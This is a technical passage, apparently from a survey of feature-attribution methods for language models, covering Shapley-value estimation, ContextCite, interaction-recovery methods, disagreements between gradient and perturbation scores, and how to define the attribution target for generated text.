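Sarpong and Commey outline the proof, which also shows how the Shapley value treats interactions. Any *F* equals its value on the empty input plus a sum of terms, each of which adds a fixed amount when all the members of one group are present. In the example, "never" alone adds −1, "fails" alone adds −4, and the pair adds 7. Parts outside a group get nothing from its term by the dummy axiom, and its members share the amount equally by symmetry and efficiency. By linearity, a part's score is the sum of its shares, so "never"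 gets −1 + 3.5 = 2.5 and "fails" gets −4 + 3.5 = −0.5. These two scores don't show that the words had an interaction worth 7.

The axioms also don't determine what it means for a part to be absent, so the Shapley value is unique only after the analyst has chosen a perturbation operator. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defines *F*(*S*) as the model's expected output when only the parts in *S* are known, then simplifies the calculation by treating the parts as independent. But the words in a sentence depend heavily on each other, and most random subsets of a review's words are not sentences.

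An exact calculation requires computing *F* for every subset of the $n$ parts, which takes $2^n$ runs. That is 4 runs for two parts, about a million for 20, and 2.2 trillion for the 41 sentences of an average HotpotQA example.

### Permutation sampling and KernelSHAP

Permutation sampling estimates the average from randomly sampled orderings. For each ordering, the analyst starts with the empty input, adds the parts one at a time, and credits each part with the resulting change in the output. An ordering of *n* parts takes *n* + 1 runs, but the runs on the empty and full inputs can be reused for every ordering. The estimate is unbiased, and its variance is inversely proportional to the number of orderings sampled.

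Miglani and colleagues used Shapley values to study a prompt that contained four labelled example reviews and asked for the sentiment of a fifth, "I really liked the movie, it had a captivating plot!" They treated each example as one part and used the prompt without examples as the reference. All four examples had negative scores for the answer "Positive". The lowest score, −0.28, was for "I loved it, it was an amazing story!", which was itself labelled "Positive". The scores summed to −0.56, so the examples together made the model less confident in the correct answer.

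KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates the same values by regression. It follows LIME's procedure without the step that selects *K* words, and it gives a run with |*z*| parts present the weight

$$\pi(z) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|z|}\,|z|\,(n-|z|)}.$$

For ten parts, the weight is 0.1 for a subset of one or nine parts and 0.0014 for a subset of five. KernelSHAP thus weights nearly empty texts as heavily as nearly complete ones, whereas LIME gives high weights only to nearly complete texts. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full input, so the linear function must match the model exactly on both, which enforces completeness.

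Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights and all $2^n$ subsets, the regression coefficients equal the Shapley values. LIME's own weights do not guarantee this. In practice KernelSHAP also uses a sample of the subsets, and they report that it needs fewer runs than permutation sampling for similar accuracy, because each run helps estimate every part's score.

### ContextCite

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applies the surrogate idea to generated text to identify which sentences of a supplied context led a model to write a particular response.

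The algorithm first splits the context into *d* sentences. For each run it draws a random vector *v* that keeps every sentence with a probability of one half, independently of the others, and deletes the rest. The model then re-scores its original response *R* to the question *Q*, which gives the probability $p = p(R \mid \text{shortened context}, Q)$. The next step converts this probability to a logit, $y = \ln \frac{p}{1-p}$. After *N* runs, LASSO fits a linear function to the results by minimising

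$$\sum_{j=1}^{N} \Big( y_j - b - \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i v_{ji} \Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_i|,$$

where $v_{ji}$ is 1 if run *j* kept sentence *i* and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_i$ is the attribution score of sentence *i*. The second term penalises large weights, and a higher λ sets more of them to zero.

The conversion to logits is necessary because a linear function can predict any number, while a probability must lie between 0 and 1. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes the drawback that the coefficients then measure changes in the logit, which are further removed from the model's decision than changes in probability. The choice between a logit and a log-probability hardly matters for a long response, because its probability *p* is usually so small that 1 − *p* is close to 1 and the two are nearly equal.

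ContextCite needs about 32 runs. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a 98-sentence article, and 32 runs were enough to identify the two sentences mainly responsible for the answer. Ordinary regression could not do this, because 32 results cannot determine 99 unknowns (98 weights and an intercept).

Sparsity makes the smaller number of runs possible. If only *k* of the *d* sentences affect the response, LASSO can find them with a number of runs proportional to *k* log *d*. With *k* fixed, going from 100 sentences to 200 raises the requirement by about 15%, whereas ordinary regression would need twice as many runs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested for sparsity by counting the sentences whose removal changed the response's probability by at least a factor of two, and found few of them even in long contexts. When the parts are single words, the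 response depends on more of them and they interact more strongly. The linear function was less accurate for words, and word-level scores may need more runs.

To explain one statement in a response, the analyst re-scores only that statement's tokens and leaves the generated prefix in place. The same runs can be reused for every statement. But keeping the prefix can hide the source of a claim. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old.", the age follows from the previous sentence, so the context may get no credit for the age.

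Deleting sentences can also change what the remaining ones mean. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "He" refers to John.

ContextCite gives all its runs equal weight, so its function has to fit the model's behaviour on half-empty contexts as well as nearly complete ones. Leaving aside the penalty and sampling error, each weight is the average effect of a sentence over all subsets of the others, weighted equally, which game theorists call the Banzhaf value. It can differ considerably from the Shapley value when sentences repeat each other. Suppose that five sentences state the same fact and any one of them raises the logit by 8. Each has a Shapley value of 1.6, for a total of 8, but a Banzhaf value of only 0.5, because a sentence makes a difference only when the other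 four are missing, which happens in one subset out of 16.

### Sampling noise

Scores computed from random subsets vary between runs because each run draws different subsets. Leave-one-out scores vary only by rounding if the model and the perturbation are fixed.

Suppose that "never fails" appears in a 100-word review, that no other word interacts with these two, and that the analyst samples 25 orderings, which takes about 2,500 model runs. "Fails" gets a contribution of 3 in orderings where "never" precedes it and −4 in the others. Its true Shapley value is −0.5, but the standard error is 0.7, so the estimate has the wrong sign about one time in five. With 100 orderings, the sign is wrong about one time in 15. The scores add up to the correct total every time, so checking completeness does not detect the error.

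ContextCite can be even less stable when facts are redundant. If five sentences state the same fact, each run has a 1 in 32 chance of dropping all five. In 36% of cases, none of the 32 runs does so, and the data given to the regression contain no evidence that any of the five matters. Another execution may include a run that drops all five and give the sentences substantial scores.

Ribeiro and colleagues describe LIME as fairly robust to sampling noise because it weights runs by their closeness to the original text. The weights reduce the influence of distant texts, but they also leave fewer runs to determine the fit, which by itself increases the noise.

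Repeating the procedure with new random subsets shows how much the scores vary, but not whether a linear function suits the model. To test the linear fit, Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest holding out a few runs and checking how well the surrogate predicts them. If it predicts them poorly, adding more runs may not help.

### Fewer runs per explanation

**Bandit allocation.** ContextCite chooses all its subsets at random, including many that provide little information. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) uses earlier results to choose each subset. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler divides a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payoffs. Here the machines are context sentences, and the payoff is the average log-probability per token of the original response.

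The method, called CAMAB, keeps a probability distribution over the sentences' weights, which represents its current estimates and their uncertainty. In each round it draws a set of weights from this distribution, runs the model with only the sentences whose drawn weights are positive, and updates the distribution with the result. Sentences that clearly support the response are nearly always included, while those with uncertain weights are included in some rounds and left out of others, so the method continues to test them.

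Pan and colleagues report needing up to 30% fewer runs than existing methods. On HotpotQA with Llama-3.1-8B, they measured how similar the model's answer remained after removing the top-ranked sentence, where a lower value means that the method found a more important sentence:

| Runs | CAMAB | ContextCite | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.525 | 0.605 | 0.668 |
| 40 | 0.509 | 0.601 | 0.562 |
| 60 | 0.511 | 0.598 | 0.527 |

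CAMAB's advantage over SHAP nearly disappears by 60 runs, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that SHAP and ContextCite may do better when runs are plentiful. SHAP also beats ContextCite at 40 runs in the table, whereas Cohen-Wang and colleagues found their own regression better than KernelSHAP's. The table doesn't show which of the two is better, because ContextCite ran with its own target score while the other two methods used the average log-probability.

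Pan and colleagues also argue that CAMAB captures interactions through the matrix that records its uncertainty. But the update to that matrix depends only on which sentences were present together, not on the resulting payoff, and the final scores are still the weights of a linear function.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) trains one surrogate that it applies to unseen examples, instead of fitting a new one for every response. Its method, AT2, learns to use the model's attention weights to predict the effect of removing a source. Each new explanation then takes little compute, but AT2, unlike ContextCite, needs access to the attention weights.

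*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the language model's runs on altered inputs with a vote among similar passages. The method stores each context token with a vector that represents the text before it. To explain a response token, it computes the vector for the question and the response so far and finds the *K* closest stored vectors. The tokens stored with those vectors then vote, with closer ones counting more. The payoff is 1 if the vote favours the token that the model wrote and 0 otherwise.

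Exact Shapley values are practical to compute for this payoff. A stored token can change the vote only if it is among the *K* nearest and tips the majority, so an algorithm can count the relevant subsets instead of trying each one. For *N* context tokens, the algorithm's running time grows with $N^2$ rather than $2^N$.

For example, suppose that the response token is "1975", *K* is 1, and the three closest stored tokens are "1975", "1980" and another "1975", in order of distance. Their Shapley values are 5/6, −1/6 and 1/3. The nearest match gets most of the credit, and "1980" has a negative value because it would be chosen over the second "1975" if the first were missing.

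These are exact Shapley values of the vote, not of the language model. A stored token can get a positive score only if it is identical to the response token, so "Horrific" cannot get credit for the answer "Negative". The method suits names, years and numbers that a model may have copied from its context, the kind of keywords Xiao and colleagues designed it for.

### Recovering interactions

A linear surrogate gives each part of the input a fixed effect, regardless of which other parts are present. For "never" and "fails", the best linear fit to the four target scores is −0.75 + 2.5 × never − 0.5 × fails. It predicts 1.25 for the full sentence, where the model gives 3, and −1.25 for "Her acting fails to impress", where the model gives −3. The fit is off by 1.75 in all four cases, and more runs will not reduce this error.

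SPEX adds terms for groups of parts to the surrogate. It writes the target score as

$$F(S) \approx \sum_{T \in \mathcal{K}} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, c_T,$$

where $\mathcal{K}$ is a small collection of groups and $c_T$ is the strength of group *T*. The sign depends on whether an even or odd number of the group's members are present. In the example, the coefficient for the pair is 1.75, exactly the error that the linear function left.

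Finding the right groups is difficult because a text of 100 parts has 79 million groups of up to five parts. Kang and colleagues assume that most coefficients are close to zero and borrow a technique from error-correcting codes, which recover messages from noisy signals. They choose masking patterns so that each set of results mixes many coefficients, but in some sets only one of them is large. They then change the patterns in a planned way. A group's coefficient changes sign only when they switch an odd number of its members, so the sequence of signs works like a coded message that identifies the members. The code tolerates some errors. Once the algorithm finds a coefficient, it accounts for it in the other mixtures, which makes further groups easier to identify.

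This makes it practical to measure interactions in inputs of up to about 1,000 parts, but an input with 100 parts still takes about 20,000 runs. Methods such as MExGen instead limit the number of parts by scoring paragraphs before sentences, and they do not measure interactions explicitly.

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of runs by about a factor of ten in *ProxySPEX*. They observed that important interactions usually contain smaller important ones. For example, if "never", "fails" and "impress" matter as a group, some of the pairs among them probably matter too. In their tests, more than 80% of the groups formed by removing one member from an important group were also important.

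ProxySPEX first runs the language model on random subsets and fits gradient-boosted trees to the results. Each of these small decision trees corrects the errors of the previous ones. A tree that splits on whether "never" is present and then on whether "fails" is present can represent their interaction. The algorithm then extracts the coefficients $c_T$ from the trees and keeps the largest; about 200 are enough. The analyst can calculate Shapley or Banzhaf values from these coefficients without running the language model again.

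Across four datasets, ProxySPEX predicted the model's output on new random subsets about 15% to 25% better than LASSO, whose accuracy stopped improving as the number of runs grew. This is good evidence that interactions, not only too few runs, limit linear surrogates. Compared with SPEX, ProxySPEX reduced time by a smaller factor than it reduced runs, about three for a small sentiment classifier and five for a model that matches images with captions.

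The evidence for the hierarchy comes from only 20 samples each of sentiment analysis and image captioning, neither of which involves generating text. The trees could also miss an interaction that has no visible effect in smaller groups. They grow one split at a time, so if neither of two words has an average effect alone, nothing favors splitting on either one first.

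## Where gradient and perturbation scores agree and differ

Attribution methods often rank the words of the same prompt differently. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Noise and poor settings may explain some of the disagreement, but the methods also disagree when every score is exact.

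### Four small functions

Let *a* and *b* stand for two words, each with a value of 1 when the word is present and 0 when it is absent. The input contains both words and the reference contains neither. The Shapley values below set an absent word to its reference value, a variant that *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) calls Baseline Shapley. The scores for *a* and *b*, in that order, are:

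| Behaviour of the model | *F* | Gradient times input | Leave-one-out | Integrated Gradients | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either word is enough | $a + b - ab$ | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| Both words are necessary | $ab$ | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| One word saturates the output | $\sigma(10a - 5)$ | 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| One word enters twice | $a^2 b$ | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | ⅔, ⅓ | ½, ½ |

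When a review contains both "horrific" and "dreadful", a classifier may behave like the function *a* + *b* − *ab*, in which either word is enough to produce the full output. Gradient times input and leave-one-out then assign zero to both words, although together they account for the whole output. The gradient score is zero because the slope with respect to *a* is 1 − *b*, which is zero when *b* = 1, and the leave-one-out score is zero because deleting one word changes nothing. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values assign ½ to each word because they also use inputs from which the other word is partly or wholly missing. A score of ½ does not mean that deleting one word would halve the target score, so zero is the right score for someone who wants to know whether a single deletion would change the label.

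When both words are necessary, each leave-one-out score is 1 because deleting either word removes the whole effect. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values again give ½ and ½, so they cannot distinguish this case from redundancy. The leave-one-out scores can, because they sum to 0 when either word is enough and to 2 when both are necessary, while the target score changes by 1 in both cases. A sum far below the true change suggests redundancy, and a sum far above it suggests that parts work only in combination, although the two effects can cancel in a long prompt.

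Saturation makes only the plain gradient misleading. At *a* = 1 the sigmoid is almost flat, so its slope is just 0.07, even though removing the word would lower the output by 0.99. Integrated Gradients avoids the problem because its path crosses the steep part of the curve.

Scores can agree across the gradient-based and inference-based families and differ within them. For the two functions of redundancy and combination, gradient times input matches leave-one-out, and Integrated Gradients matches the Shapley value. The family determines what access to the model an analyst needs, but the scores depend more on whether a method stays at the actual input, changes one part of it, or covers the range between the input and the reference.

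Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, prove that Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree on every function that is a sum of separate effects and plain products of different inputs. Halfway along the straight path, every input in the example has a value of ½, and at a general point it has a value of α. For these functions, the derivative at that point equals the average effect of adding part *i* when each other part is present with probability α. A particular set of *k* of the other *n* − 1 parts is then present, with the rest absent, with probability $\alpha^k(1-\alpha)^{n-1-k}$. Averaging over the path gives

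$$\int_0^1 \alpha^k (1-\alpha)^{n-1-k}\, d\alpha = \frac{k!\,(n-1-k)!}{n!},$$

which is exactly the weight of that set in Shapley's formula.

Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value no longer agree when *a* is squared, as in $a^2b$. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) explains that Integrated Gradients divides such a term in proportion to the exponents, while the Shapley value divides it equally. For $a^{100}b$, Integrated Gradients gives *a* a score of 100/101 and the Shapley value gives it ½, because the Shapley value uses only inputs of 0 and 1, where $a^{100}$ and *a* are equal.

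A prompt either contains a word or doesn't, so $a^2b$ and $ab$ have the same value for every prompt. The extra credit that Integrated Gradients gives *a* comes entirely from intermediate inputs that match no text. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn hold that the choice of method should depend on its purpose, and for questions about removing words this favours the Shapley value. The practical difference may be small. Feng and colleagues found only modest differences between the two methods when they fitted small networks to functions of five and eight inputs, but those inputs were numbers in a table, not tokens.

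### When a gradient predicts a removal

Gradient times input estimates the leave-one-out score for one perturbation operator, replacing a token's embedding with zeros. A Taylor expansion around the actual input gives the relation:

$$F(x) - F(x \text{ with } x_i = 0) = \nabla_{x_i} F(x) \cdot x_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\, x_i^\top H_i\, x_i + \dots$$

Here $H_i$ is the matrix of second derivatives of *F* with respect to the embedding of token *i*. The left-hand side is the leave-one-out score, and the first term on the right is gradient times input. The two agree when the remaining terms are small, that is, when *F* is nearly linear as that one embedding shrinks to zero.

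Interactions between words do not make the estimate less accurate, because all the other words stay fixed. The function $ab$ is linear in each word separately, so its gradient gives the exact effect of removing either one. In $a^2b$, the first-order term for *a* is 2, and subtracting the second-order correction of 1 gives the correct leave-one-out score of 1.

The size of the change matters too. If *a* falls from 1 to 0.99 in the sigmoid example, the output falls by 0.00070 and the gradient predicts 0.00066. If *a* falls to 0, the output falls by 0.99 but the gradient predicts only 0.07. A normalisation layer cancels changes in a vector's length, so gradient times input can be zero even when removing the embedding would change the output considerably.

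If a token is replaced by a word with embedding *e*, the first-order estimate of the drop in $F$ is $\nabla_{x_i} F(x) \cdot (x_i - e)$. Deletion has no matching formula because it moves all the later tokens forward. Gradient times input and deletion scores can therefore disagree because of curvature in $F$ or because deleting a token differs from zeroing its embedding. An analyst can separate the two causes by zeroing the embeddings of a few highly scored tokens and comparing the actual drops in $F$ with those predicted by gradient times input.

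### Why relevance propagation diverges from leave-one-out

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs only about one backward pass, so it would be a convenient substitute for leave-one-out if the scores agreed. In transformers they often do not, which You et al. attribute to LRP's rules for products and for the softmax.

Their example for products multiplies three inputs, 2, 3 and 4, to get 24. Removing any one of them reduces the output to zero, so each leave-one-out score is 24. AttnLRP's scores, which depend on the order of multiplication, are either 6, 6 and 12 or 12, 6 and 6. Both sets add up to 24, while the leave-one-out scores add up to 72. When inputs multiply, a method that divides a fixed total can match the pattern of leave-one-out scores but not their size, which is why You and colleagues compare the methods by correlation.

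One test of the product rule used two small networks that classify handwritten digits. The networks used attention without a softmax and had identical weights, but multiplied the attention matrices in different orders. Leave-one-out and Integrated Gradients each gave the same scores for both networks, while AttnLRP's scores for the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79. AttnLRP's correlation with leave-one-out was 0.07 in one network and −0.07 in the other. Integrated Gradients had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out, so a method can give equivalent networks the same scores and still disagree with leave-one-out.

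The softmax rule relies on a first-order approximation, which fails when similarities are large but nearly equal. For example, if two tokens both have a similarity of 10, each gets an attention weight of 0.5. A linear estimate from the slope gives a drop of 2.5 in one token's weight when its similarity is set to zero, but the weight can fall by at most 0.5. You et al. also describe an error when all similarities are near zero. The softmax still spreads attention evenly, and relevance propagation can credit every token even if removing any one of them would change almost nothing.

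To measure the effect, they compared AttnLRP with the older rule of Ali and colleagues, now known as CP-LRP, which treats attention weights as constants. The model was BERT, fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of short film-review sentences (SST) and full reviews (IMDB). For the leave-one-out scores, they masked one token at a time and measured the fall in the predicted class's logit. The average correlations with those scores were:

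| Method | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |

On SST, holding attention weights constant in only the last six of BERT's twelve layers raised AttnLRP's correlation from 0.22 to 0.55, while doing so in only the first six raised it to 0.29. You et al. conclude that softmax propagation causes much of the error, mainly in the middle and later layers. The IMDB results support this less well, since no combination of layers exceeded 0.30 and changing only the last three lowered the correlation to 0.21. Holding the weights constant, as CP-LRP does, also removes the equal split between attention weights and values, so the comparison cannot show how much of the SST improvement comes from avoiding the softmax rule.

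The figures for Integrated Gradients may be low partly because You and colleagues divided each set of scores by its sum before computing the correlation. Dividing by a negative sum reverses every sign, so scores that agreed with leave-one-out would count as disagreeing.

A low correlation with leave-one-out also does not prove that an attribution method is poor. You et al. removed tokens cumulatively, once starting from the lowest score and once from the highest, and measured the gap between the resulting curves, where a larger gap indicates a better ranking. On IMDB, where they removed blocks of 16 tokens, the gap was 3.14 for leave-one-out, 6.36 for AttnLRP and 6.75 for CP-LRP. In a long review with many redundant words, the effect of removing one word does not reliably predict the effect of removing fifty, so leave-one-out is not a neutral standard for every purpose.

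### What the impossibility theorem rules out

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues ask what attribution scores reveal about how a model responds to changes near the actual input, such as whether slightly increasing one input would raise or lower the output. Their theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, as Integrated Gradients and Shapley values do. It requires only a weak form of linearity. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input must get the score it would get from its own function alone.

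The theorem considers any rule that looks at the scores and chooses between two hypotheses, such as "rising" and "falling". Let specificity be the rule's worst-case probability of being right when the first hypothesis is true, and sensitivity the same probability for the second. Then

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule based on the scores can guarantee better results than guessing.

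Two functions of one input show why. Let *F* rise steadily from 0 at the reference, *a* = 0, to 1 at the input, *a* = 1, and continue to rise. Let *G* rise from 0 to 1.2 at *a* = 0.8, then fall to 1 at *a* = 1 and continue to fall. Completeness requires a score of 1 for both, although *F* is rising at the input and *G* is falling. The example extends to models with more inputs by linearity.

The theorem needs an input that can vary over an interval around its actual value, and a reference outside the part of the interval the question is about. It also needs a class of models flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition. Bilodeau and colleagues state the result for continuous inputs, including embeddings, and say the same proof works for discrete inputs with more than a few possible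 values.

The theorem limits the conclusions that a user can draw from Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, which satisfy both of its requirements. Sarpong and Commey therefore overstate the result when they summarise it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. Nguyen points out that Integrated Gradients falls outside the theorem on a mixture-of-experts model, where changes in routing make the method incomplete, but failing a condition of the theorem does not make its scores reliable.

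The guarantee that fails is a worst-case one, so scores could still be informative for the networks that training produces. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then tested whether the scores could predict if a model was sensitive to an input and in which direction it responded. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values performed close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but no better than guessing on images. None of the experiments used text, so they give only indirect evidence about language models.

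The theorem leaves several reliable options:

- **Very small changes.** A gradient correctly distinguishes sensitive from insensitive inputs if the change is small enough. This is of limited use for text, where replacing a word is a large change.
- **Linear models.** All the methods that Bilodeau and colleagues tested recover a linear model's behaviour exactly.
- **Repeated runs.** If the output cannot change faster than a rate *L*, then *n* random tests of changes up to δ detect an effect of size ε with a probability of at least $1 - (1 - 2\varepsilon/(L\delta))^n$, without false alarms.

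With *L* = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs detect the effect of a single input 92% of the time. For ten inputs that can change together, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a detection rate above 90% takes about 20,000 runs. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so searching all the dimensions of an embedding this way is infeasible. But a specific question about text, such as whether deleting the third sentence lowers the probability of the answer, takes only two runs. Bilodeau and colleagues advise defining the question first and, where possible, answering it by running the model.

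### Computation, memory and access

The amount of computation depends on the number of output scores as well as the method. Wu and colleagues give the growth rates for a prompt of *N* words and an answer of *M* words: leave-one-out needs forward runs in proportion to *N*, while gradient times input needs backward passes in proportion to *M*. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens in 40 sentences and an answer of 200 tokens, the totals are:

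| Method | One target score for the whole answer | A separate target score for each answer token |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 forward, 1 backward | 1 forward, 200 backward |
| Integrated Gradients, 50 steps | 50 forward, 50 backward | 50 forward, 10,000 backward |
| Leave-one-out by token | 1,001 forward | 1,001 forward |
| Leave-one-out by sentence | 41 forward | 41 forward |

The log-probability of a 200-token answer is the sum of its token log-probabilities, so one backward pass gives the gradient for the whole answer. Finding which prompt tokens affected each answer token requires a separate backward pass for each answer token. Inference-based methods avoid these extra passes because re-scoring the answer gives all 200 token probabilities in one forward pass.

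Leave-one-out can therefore take less computation than gradient methods. If a backward pass takes about as much computation as a forward pass, explaining the whole answer takes the equivalent of 2 forward passes with gradient times input, 41 with leave-one-out by sentence, 100 with Integrated Gradients and 1,001 with leave-one-out by token. Explaining every answer token separately takes the least computation with leave-one-out by sentence, which still needs 41 passes, compared with 201 for gradient times input and 10,050 for Integrated Gradients. However, leave-one-out by sentence gives only 40 scores for each target, compared with 1,000 from the gradient methods.

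Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for 40 sentences. Estimating them from 25 random orderings takes 977 model runs, while a sparse linear surrogate such as ContextCite may need only 32. AttriBoT can reduce the work for leave-one-out much further by caching and using smaller proxy models.

Backward passes also need more memory, because the software has to keep intermediate values from each layer until the backward pass reaches it. For a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, keeping just one vector per token and layer for these 1,200 tokens takes about 0.3 gigabytes at two bytes per number, and each layer produces many such vectors. Recomputing some of them during the backward pass saves memory but takes longer. Integrated Gradients can process its 50 steps one after another, so it need not use more memory than a single gradient. Forward runs can discard most intermediate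 values immediately, and an analyst can split the runs across several machines.

Access to the model may determine the choice of method before computation becomes a factor. Gradient-based methods need the model's weights. Re-scoring needs an interface that returns the probabilities of a supplied answer. Some interfaces report probabilities only for newly generated tokens. That is enough for a single-token label, but for the 200-token answer, an analyst would have to generate a new answer after each deletion and compare it with the original. For 40 sentences, this means generating up to 8,000 tokens if the new answers are no longer than the original.

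## Defining the target when the output is a whole text

A classifier returns one label, so an analyst mainly has to choose which score of that label to explain. For a generated answer, the analyst must also choose whether the target is one token or many, and whether attribution goes to the prompt alone or also to the text the model has already written. In the paper that introduced the Attribution Contract, Nguyen argues that attribution scores for generated text have no fixed meaning until the analyst makes these choices. In a contract, the analyst specifies the target score, what stays fixed, which output to explain, how the model generates text, and which parts of the input can receive scores.

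### Three questions about one translation

Take the model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". An analyst could ask at least three different questions about it:

| Setting | Question | Target score | Parts that receive scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local next-token | Which earlier tokens led the model to write "noir"? | $\log p(y_4 \mid x, y_{<4})$ | prompt and generated prefix |
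| Prompt-conditioned | Given "Le chien est", which prompt words led to "noir"? | $\log p(y_4 \mid x, y_{<4})$ | prompt |
| Span-level | Which prompt words led to the whole sentence? | $\sum_{t=1}^{4} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ | prompt |

Suppose the log-probability of "noir" is −1 on the full input, −4 without "black", −8 without the prefix "Le chien est" and −10 without either. In the local setting, the Shapley values are 2.5 for "black" and 6.5 for the prefix. The prefix gets most of the credit because an adjective is likely to follow it.

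In the prompt-conditioned setting, the prefix stays in the input and cannot receive a score. "Black" now gets 3, the difference between −1 and −4. This is higher than 2.5 because "black" has more effect once the prefix has made an adjective likely. The 3 measures only what "black" contributes when the prefix is already there, whereas the local scores add up to 9, the joint contribution of "black" and the prefix.

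The span-level setting adds up the effects on all four French words. Removing one prompt word at a time and re-scoring the original translation might lower the log-probabilities by these amounts:

| Removed word | Le | chien | est | noir | Whole sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| dog | 0.2 | 5.0 | 0 | 0.1 | 5.3 |
| is | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| black | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 3.1 |

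"Dog" now has the highest score, although it is almost unrelated to "noir". A span-level score is the sum of the prompt-conditioned scores for each token, so a few output words that depend heavily on the prompt can dominate the explanation of a long answer.

Leave-one-out gives the prompt the same scores whether or not the prefix can also receive a score, because it changes one part at a time and keeps everything else. For example, "Black" gets 3 either way. The prompt's scores do change with Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, because these methods then also evaluate inputs in which the prefix is partly or wholly missing.

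A masked-diffusion model such as Steerling-8B fills in a text over several passes instead of writing from left to right, so there is no fixed next token. If it completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", an analyst can also ask which pass determined the choice of Paris over another capital. To find out, Nguyen suggests disturbing one pass and then running the remaining passes, since removing a prompt word cannot identify the pass.

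### How much the choice changes the scores

Nguyen used Integrated Gradients in the local setting to measure attribution in OLMoE-1B-7B on 120 questions from Natural Questions Open, a public question-answering dataset. The generated prefix received 29% of the absolute attribution, and the question received 25%.

Nguyen then repeated the attribution with the prefix held fixed, by using each generated token's own embedding as its reference. The new ranking of the prompt tokens had an average rank correlation of only 0.63 with the old one, and the two shared 56% of their five highest-scored tokens. Deleting the prefix scores from a local explanation therefore doesn't produce a prompt-conditioned one.

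The choice of target score for a single token mattered about as much, with rank correlations of 0.47 to 0.62. The rankings shared 43% to 60% of their top five tokens. Many users leave the choice of target score to their software. The perturbation-based class in Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes* explains the log-probability by default, with the probability as an option. It can score the prompt for each output token and for the whole response, but LIME and KernelSHAP give only whole-response scores. If the user doesn't supply a response, the software generates one of up to 25 tokens.

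These correlations come from one method on one model with short answers. Part of the reordering could be numerical error, since Integrated Gradients was far from converging on this model when its expert routing could change along the path. Comparing two runs that differ only in their number of steps would show how much of the reordering is numerical error. But the three target scores would give different attributions regardless of this experiment, because their formulas have different gradients.

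### Reading prefix scores as prompt scores

Attribution scores for a generated token show which earlier tokens helped to predict it, and the model's own last few words nearly always do. If a model's summary of a document contains a false statement, a standard attribution method may therefore give high scores to the words just before the false ones and low scores to the document, even if the document contributed to the error. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for concluding from such scores that the document had nothing to do with the error.

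The two readings call for different fixes. If the model invented the statement from its own earlier words, a developer should look at how it generates text, but if a misleading passage prompted the statement, the developer should fix the passage. Nguyen recommends holding the prefix fixed and scoring only the document, with the false words as the target.

That advice works for the first appearance of an error but can fail for later ones, because a fixed prefix that already contains the error can hide its source, just as a birth year in the prefix can hide the source of an age. The analyst then has to trace the error back to its first appearance or explain both passages together.

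### Asking why this token and not that one

Another way to narrow the question is to name an alternative. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, gave GPT-2 the prompt "Can you stop the dog from" and asked why it predicted "barking" instead of "crying", or instead of "walking". For an actual token *a* and an alternative *b*, the target score can be

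$$F(x) = z_a - z_b = \log p(a \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p(b \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

When the target is a contrast, logits and log-probabilities give the same result because the softmax divides both probabilities by the same sum.

Without an alternative, according to Yin and Neubig, gradient times input usually gives its highest score to the token immediately before the prediction. An invented example shows why a contrast helps. The middle three columns give the fall in each word's logit after removing one word of the prompt:

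| Removed word | barking | crying | walking | barking, not crying | barking, not walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| dog | 4.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| from | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 0 | 0.1 |

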